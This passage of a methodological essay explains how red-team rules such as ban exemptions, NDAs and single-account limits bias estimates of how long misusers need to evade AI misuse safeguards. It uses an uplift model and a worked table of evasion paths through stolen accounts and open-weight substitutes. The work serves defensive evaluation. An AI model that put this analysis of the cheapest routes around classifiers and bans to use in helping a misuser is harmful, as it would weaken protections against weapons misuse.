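Losing a few people can matter a great deal when few are good enough to succeed. Suppose only ten people could break a certain safeguard, each with an independent 20% chance of doing so in the time allowed. If all ten take part, the chance that nobody succeeds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If legal doubt, vetting and a non-disclosure agreement leave only three, that chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. The programme could replace the other seven with less able testers and still report the same number of hours.

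Vetting can also reduce how much work the remaining testers do. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI commissions work from its network of outside red-teamers at its discretion, and that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. That may suit a specialist who checks the accuracy of answers, but it is far too little for someone searching for a universal jailbreak, which took testers of Anthropic's filters 27 hours or more on average.

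A developer can get some idea of the loss from its own records of how many people applied, how many it rejected, and how many withdrew after reading the agreement. It can also ask those who withdrew whether the terms or the pay put them off. This takes little effort, though it misses people who never applied.

### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Developers have a good reason to limit safe harbors. Under a broad promise not to ban researchers, someone who wants help with a weapon could call himself a researcher and keep his account while he went on trying. Anthropic has reported that fraudsters already obtain accounts through security research programmes. In the debate over child abuse material, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn suggested that immunity could cover only a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude impostors but also most independent testers.

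Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects people based on what they do, not on their job title. A person claims the protection afterwards by showing that they followed the rules, and a misuser who can't show this isn't protected. The Justice Department takes the same approach when it warns that calling something research doesn't excuse extortion.

A safe harbor limited to honest researchers works well for lawsuits. A developer that promises not to sue them gives up very little, because a court can take its time examining the facts and anyone who misuses the model remains liable. Such a safe harbor works much less well for account bans. If the developer keeps an account open while it decides whether the owner is honest, the owner may get all the answers he needs before the decision, and a later ban won't remove what he has learned.

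Advance registration is meant to close this gap. In the scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketch, a researcher files a form with his name, account key, affiliation, topic and timetable before starting. When the developer's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching form and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check whether a recognized institution backs the researcher, whether the violations fit the stated plan, and whether he has broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

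The first check would stop most impostors, but it is a problem for the many capable jailbreakers who have no institution. Southen, the paper's example of an unfair suspension, is listed as one of its authors without an affiliation. Longpre and colleagues would let universities and non-profits vouch for people and take responsibility for misuse through their access keys, which could help outsiders who find a willing sponsor. But a sponsor that bears the blame for mistakes will be cautious too, so some of the selection would move from the developer to the sponsor.

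Appeals also reduce the time left for testing. The GPT-5.5 bounty ran for 95 days at most, so one 30-day appeal would use up almost a third of the period. In short programmes, the developer needs to decide appeals within a day or two.

Reviewing a tester's suspension after it happens has one advantage for measurement over a blanket exemption from bans. The developer enforces its rules against the tester as it would against anyone else, so the record shows when a real misuser would have lost his account. The developer can then restore the tester's access and let him continue.

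How widely a developer offers account protection should depend on how dangerous the answers are. When testers use proxy questions, an impostor gains little from a protected account, so the developer can protect anyone who registers, with or without an institution. When the answers could help someone build a weapon, it is reasonable to protect only people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, and to accept that this group will be smaller and less varied than the people it stands in for.

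## Adjusting the result and reporting it

When an assessor finds that a rule hides a path the modelled attacker would take, the developer has six possible responses. In order of preference, it can:

1. relax the rule
2. test the missing path separately
3. compensate testers with other access
4. ask experts for an estimate
5. add a margin of safety
6. narrow the claim to the paths that testers tried

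The responses near the top produce measurements, and those further down rely more on judgement. A programme usually needs several responses, because its rules hide different attack paths.

### When each response is justified

Relaxing a rule is the best response when the rule protects nobody, or when a narrower rule would protect people equally well. A developer can let testers attack its own fine-tuning service, or drop the requirement that they use a single prompt in a new chat, without endangering anyone outside the test. NIST suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams. Relaxing a rule improves only the testing done afterward. If a developer starts allowing scripts in the sixth week, the hours from the first five weeks are still evidence only about manual attacks, and the developer should report the two periods separately.

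Some rules have to stay, but testers can often test a forbidden path in separate parts that the rules allow, as they do with seeded accounts and separate ban evaluations. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar test for patching. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the daily update has little to fix, and the main evaluation gives almost no evidence of how well patching works. The developer can instead write several variations of a known jailbreak and give each one to a different tester, which produces many observations of patching from a single discovery.

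Separate tests can credit the wrong safeguard, though. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studied AI assistants for biology that add controls to the model provider's own blocking. Two set-ups passed its test of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A later breakdown attributed 55.3 points of the score to the provider's blocking, and −4.3 and 0.0 to the two added controls. The paper concludes that evaluators should test the whole access path users get. A developer that adds up separate results should therefore also run a few complete attempts, from opening an account to a graded answer, to check whether the total is about right.

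Extra access can make up for a lack of time, skill or information, but not for a ban on a method. It also gives testers an advantage of unknown size, which the developer can measure by giving the access to half of them and comparing the hours the two halves spend.

When a step is illegal or too dangerous to test, an expert estimate is justified, but it should cover only that step. For example, experts can estimate how long it might take to buy a stolen login, while the red team measures the hours spent getting answers from the model. The experts should commit to a figure before they see the red team's result, because afterwards they will know which figure would let the release go ahead.

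Narrowing the claim is always honest and requires no further testing, but it may not be enough. For example, "Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" becomes "fifty contractors, each with one account that the developer had promised not to ban, found none in 1,000 hours". The narrower claim is enough to support a release decision only if other evidence covers the attack path that testers couldn't try, or if the modelled attacker wouldn't take it. Otherwise the developer has to consider releasing the model to fewer people or delaying it, which NIST lists as options for risks that a developer can't adequately manage.

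### The margin of safety

NIST defines a margin of safety as a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk the released model poses. It allows for the extra time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors may have, and for what they learn after release. NIST advises a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but doesn't say how large.

A margin is the right response to gaps that nobody can list in advance. For example, a narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 came to light within days of release, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Even at exactly 99%, a user who made 70 attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least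 once, if the attempts were independent and the user kept the account. The classifier also responds to only one known technique, so a margin is still needed to allow for the next one.

Developers can also build a margin into the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for the cyber classifiers because the model's cyber capabilities had grown. As a result, the classifiers block some harmless requests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* tested for this problem separately, with a limit of 20% on blocked harmless requests. Both set-ups failed, with upper confidence bounds of 51.8% and 40.9%.

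Developers therefore have a reason to reduce the margin later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if the classifiers have become better at recognizing harmless requests. Blocks would also fall if Anthropic had given up some of the margin. The number of blocks can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing red-team hours for both versions under the same rules could.

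A wider margin in the classifiers protects only against attacks that go through them. It doesn't stop someone who misuses a vetted customer's login to Mythos, where the classifiers are looser by design. For the same reason, developers shouldn't use a general margin to cover a specific path they already know about. A developer that doubles its required hours might feel safe, but doubling isn't enough if the missing path cuts a misuser's effort to a quarter.

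Part of the margin can be time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working completely. With their example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit, because projects already under way need time to benefit. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. That promise would not help against a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

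### The uplift model

A corrected number of hours still doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts can judge very large and very small numbers directly. For the cases in between they propose an uplift model, which converts evasion effort into the harm that the AI assistant adds per year. It uses these quantities:

- a and D are, as in the simplified formula for added harm, the attempts per year and the damage from a successful one.
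- T is the time a misuser invests, which varies from person to person. f(t) is its probability density.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours of work. It has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with the guarded assistant.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a misuser makes per hour of work when nothing blocks him.
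- E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, which comes from the red team.

The model then has four equations:

- added harm = R_post − R_none
- R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
- R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
- p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals average the chance of success over misusers with different amounts of patience. The last equation uses the red team's result. A misuser with an unguarded assistant finishes r requests after r/Q hours of work. With safeguards he finishes them E(r) hours later, so his chance of success after r/Q + E(r) hours equals his chance after r/Q hours without safeguards.

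Suppose a project takes 300 hours with an unguarded assistant and needs one request every ten hours, or 30 in all. Evading the safeguards adds 100 hours, spread evenly across the requests, so the misuser finishes after 400 hours. Someone who gives up after 350 hours has completed only about 26 requests, so he has the same chance of success as someone who gives up after about 262 hours with an unguarded assistant. In this model, safeguards prevent misuse only by slowing people down until some of them give up.

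Anyone who implements the paper's model should correct a misprint in the second equation, which covers the case without an assistant. It has p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. A developer using the printed version would subtract the risk of an unguarded assistant from the risk of a guarded one, so the added harm could never be positive and every model would look safe.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the equations' six assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them cautious. Two matter particularly when rules of engagement hide a path. The model treats the number of attempts per year as fixed, but more people might try if a path is easy, such as cheap resold access. It also treats attempts as independent, but misusers who share one jailbreak will succeed or fail together. In both cases the developer can choose a higher value for a, or calculate the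 result as if the jailbreak were already public.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead defines one measure of uplift as a ratio, the expected chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. The ratio needs no estimate of attempts or damage, but it doesn't show how much risk AI adds. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 10% to 30% are both threefold, but with twenty attempts a year, the first adds one success in 25 years and the second adds four every year. In that paper's results, the ratio did not correlate strongly with the attacker's level of operational capability, which is a reason not to assume that novices always gain the most.

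Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is probably most useful for finding which rules change a decision, because the same uncertain values of a and D apply before and after a correction.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans need 60 hours to get 30 harmful requests answered. According to the developer's logs, they would otherwise have been banned eight times. A separate team finds that replacing a banned account takes five hours.

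For simplicity, suppose that a misuser either persists until he has all the answers he needs or gives up and gains nothing. Suppose also that the share of misusers willing to spend at least t hours on evasion is exp(−t/50), so that misusers are willing to spend 50 hours on average. If there are twenty attempts a year and the answers raise the chance of success by five percentage points, an unguarded model would add one successful attack a year. The expected number of successful attacks that the guarded model adds each year then equals the share of misusers who persist.

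| What the misuser can use | Hours | Total | Share who persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers' own conditions, with no bans | 60 | 60 | 30% |
| Ordinary accounts, replaced after each ban | 60 + 8 × 5 | 100 | 14% |
| Stolen accounts, at one hour each | 60 + 8 × 1 | 68 | 26% |
| An open-weight model that answers 18 requests, and ordinary accounts | 24 + 3.2 × 5 | 40 | 45% |
| The same open-weight model and stolen accounts | 24 + 3.2 × 1 | 27 | 58% |

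The last two rows assume that effort and bans fall in proportion to the number of requests, so the 12 remaining requests take 40% of the hours and bring 40% of the bans. This is wrong if the open-weight model handles only the easy requests. Suppose the 12 hard requests took 45 of the testers' 60 hours and brought six of the eight bans. The total with ordinary accounts is then 75 hours, and 22% persist. With stolen accounts it is 51 hours, and 36% persist. The developer can check which case applies by timing each request separately during the test.

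The testers' figure of 60 hours is too low for a misuser with ordinary accounts and no substitute model, and too high for one who has both stolen accounts and the open-weight model.

The misuser will take the fastest path he can find, so the decision should be based on the time that path takes. Which paths are available to him depends on the attacker profile. If the modelled novice could buy resold access and download the open-weight model, he would have no reason to take the 100-hour path, and the relevant figure is between 27 and 51 hours, depending on which requests are left over.

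When only some misusers can use the quickest path, the developer should calculate the share for each group and then combine them. Suppose one misuser in five has both stolen accounts and the substitute, and the rest have neither. The combined share is 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 22%. Averaging the hours first gives 85 hours and a share of 18%, which is too low because the average hides the group that finds the work easy.

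The shares in the open-weight rows also need care, because the misusers in those rows gain less from the guarded model. If the 12 remaining answers provide 40% of the gain, the guarded model adds about 0.18 attacks a year (45% of 0.4), slightly more than the 0.14 in the row for ordinary accounts. If the 12 hard answers provide nearly all of the gain, it adds about 0.22, even though evading the safeguards takes 75 hours instead of 40.

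The model can also make the experts' task easier. Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.2 added attacks a year. Leaving the open-weight model aside, this requires about 80 hours of evasion effort. The red team's work accounts for 60 of those hours, so replacing accounts after eight bans would have to take the other 20, or about 2.6 hours per account. As with seeded accounts, the experts only have to judge whether getting a stolen account takes more or less time than that. If they can't agree, the developer knows that its decision depends on a guess.

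All of these shares depend on how long misusers are assumed to keep trying, and there is hardly any evidence about that. If they would spend 20 hours on average, 0.7% would persist for 100 hours and 26% for 27 hours. If they would spend 200 hours on average, 61% would persist for 100 hours and 87% for 27 hours. The order of the paths stays the same, but with the 200-hour average even the best result in the table would leave most misusers undeterred.

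### Common errors in the correction

The simplest mistake is to apply the same discount to every red-team result, such as cutting each by a third to allow for the rules. In the example, the right correction to the testers' 60 hours ranges from an increase of 67%, for a misuser with ordinary accounts, to a decrease of 55%, for one with stolen accounts and the open-weight model. Cutting by a third would move the first figure in the wrong direction and leave the second too high.

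Developers can also count bans twice. If the scoring system already adds five hours to a tester's time for each would-be ban, the recorded total is 100 hours, and an analyst who doesn't know this may add another 40. At 140 hours, the estimated share of misusers who persist is only 6%, less than half the correct share. The same error occurs if the developer actually banned testers during the exercise, because the total already includes the hours they spent replacing accounts. Sellers who promise free replacements have usually included the cost of bans in their prices, so analysts shouldn't add it again for misusers who buy from them.

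Averaging over paths can hide the effect of the rules. The average of 100, 68, 40 and 27 hours is 59, almost exactly the testers' raw result, so a developer could conclude that the rules made no difference. But a misuser with access to the fastest path needs only 27 hours, less than half the average.

The hardest error to spot is treating a guess as a measurement. In the example, a team measured the five hours for an ordinary account, but the one hour for a stolen account is an expert's estimate. Once that estimate is added to the red team's hours, the total of 68 looks as reliable as the 100. If the experts' estimates had ranged from 12 minutes to five hours, the result should be 62 to 100 hours, with 29% to 14% of misusers persisting. The developer should keep the range in every later step and mark which inputs nobody measured.

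### What recent system cards disclose

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards, but the most useful recent example of disclosure comes from SecureBio, a non-profit outside tester. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and finished on 13 November, four days before release. Readers can work out from these dates that SecureBio had 18 days in all, including one week with the versions closest to launch.

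The report also specifies the safeguards on each version. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full production safeguards. The result depended on the version. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests on SecureBio's benchmark about evading screening, whereas earlier models tested in the same way had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with production safeguards had refused throughout, so without privileged access, testers would have missed that the early version relied almost entirely on the classifiers to block these requests.

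Developers report results in other forms in their own cards. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is more informative than a statement about universal jailbreaks, because it refers to how much harm a technique could do. But the sentence doesn't give the hours of testing or the rules the testers followed, and a reviewer needs both to judge it. According to the card, Fable 5.1 keeps the biological safeguards of Fable 5.

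OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for static jailbreaks, which are fixed attack prompts, and for jailbreaks that develop over several turns of conversation. Fixed prompts don't adapt when they fail, so even a high rate of resistance to them reveals little about how the model would handle a persistent attacker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a disclosure from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. An assessor would want to know whether outside testers worked before or after that change. The card's threat modelling sections, including one on biological and chemical threats, are the place to look for the attacker profile.

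Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several models at once. One of them assesses Anthropic's exposure to highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks separately from other versions of the threat. This is sensible because a misuser can find a public jailbreak with almost no effort, so the hours that testers spent looking for one no longer matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on how much the company redacts. The AI Security Institute recommends the same general approach, in which developers show their full justification to outside reviewers and possibly publish a redacted version.

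Comparing companies is harder than comparing versions of one model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and found that the two companies used different metrics and attacks to measure resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents or tools. Their figures therefore can't be ranked. Anthropic reported that it prevented 96% of attacks, or 99.4% with additional safeguards, while OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini reported a score of 0.86 on a test of which instructions the models put first.

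Independent trackers solve part of this problem by running the same attacks on every model. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, it lists 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to get past Astra once and about 18 to get past Neon. At ten minutes per attempt, that would take about 12 hours for Astra and 3 hours for Neon, ignoring any bans.

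The conversion is rough because the ten minutes and the independence are both assumptions. A model's failures may cluster on a few questions, in which case repeating the others wouldn't help. But the conversion shows that a tracker would have to add the time per attempt and the number of flags before anyone could use its results in the uplift model.

None of these figures helps much unless the developer has said in advance what result would stop a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by impression whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He agrees with the company's decision on biology but asks what kind of higher score would have changed it. His complaint is about capability tests, but it applies equally to tests of safeguards. If a developer publishes its minimum number of hours before testing begins, it can't adjust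 the standard to fit the result.

### A reporting table

The table below is filled in for the programme in the worked example and a novice attacker. The rows cover the kinds of rules examined in earlier sections, and the entries about what the developer tested are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Rule | Path removed | Privilege granted | Tested elsewhere | Correction | Remaining doubt |
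|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One registered account, never banned | Spreading requests over many accounts | No accounts to replace | Yes: a ban team measured five hours per account | Add 40 hours for eight bans | Whether the developer would link a returning user's accounts |
| No stolen or resold access | Using someone else's login | None | No: experts guess one hour per account | Report 68 hours alongside 100 | The guess itself; vetted accounts with looser filters |
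| One hosted model in scope | Giving some requests to an open-weight model | None | Yes: the best open-weight model answered 18 of the 30 requests | Count only the other 12: 40 to 75 hours | Which requests are left; better open-weight models |
| No fine-tuning | Training a private copy that refuses less | None | Not needed: the developer offers no fine-tuning of this model | None | Changes if the service opens |
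| No automated querying | Sending thousands of variations of a request | None | Yes: staff ran a scripted attack, which took longer than 100 hours | None | Whether a cheaper source of accounts would make scripts faster |
| No trying out of answers | Learning from failures and asking follow-up questions | A verdict on every submission | No | None: treat the free verdicts as caution | Whether follow-up questions pass the filters more easily |
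| Rewards for universal jailbreaks only | Collecting narrow jailbreaks | None | Partly: the 60 hours count answers obtained by any method | Log partial successes | Whether testers neglected narrow techniques |
| Testing ends after six weeks | Slow discoveries | Filters stay unpatched | No | Margin of safety | How large it should be |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Combining different testers' tricks | None | No | Share fixed techniques among testers next time | How much misusers pool |
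| No written safe harbor | Methods that cautious testers avoid | None | No | Ask testers what they left out, and narrow the claim | People who never applied |

Each row should have an owner who updates it when the rule, the model or the market changes. "None" in the correction column needs a reason, because it can mean either that the rule hides nothing or that nobody checked.

In this example, the developer can then report the result in a few sentences: "Testers needed 60 hours for 30 requests, without bans. We estimate 100 hours for a novice who replaces banned accounts himself. If he uses the best open-weight model and buys stolen accounts, we estimate 27 to 51 hours. That range relies on an untested guess about the price of accounts. Nobody tested follow-up questions after a failed trial." A reader who disagrees with the guess can replace it and redo the calculation.

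Someone reviewing such a report should ask:

- Which attacker does the main figure describe, and did the developer choose that profile before testing began?
- Did testers attack the version that customers now use? If the developer changed it afterwards, did anyone test it again?
- Do the reported hours already include the time lost to bans?
- Which figures did somebody measure, which did an expert guess, and how far apart were the experts?
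- Which path has the lowest figure, and would the developer make the same decision if that figure were correct?
- Has the developer used the margin of safety to cover a path it knew about and could have tested?
- What result would have stopped or delayed the release?
- Do the testers agree with the developer's reading of their work? NIST recommends including their feedback in the summary of results.
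- Who outside the company has seen the unredacted evidence?
- On what date, or after what event, does the result expire?
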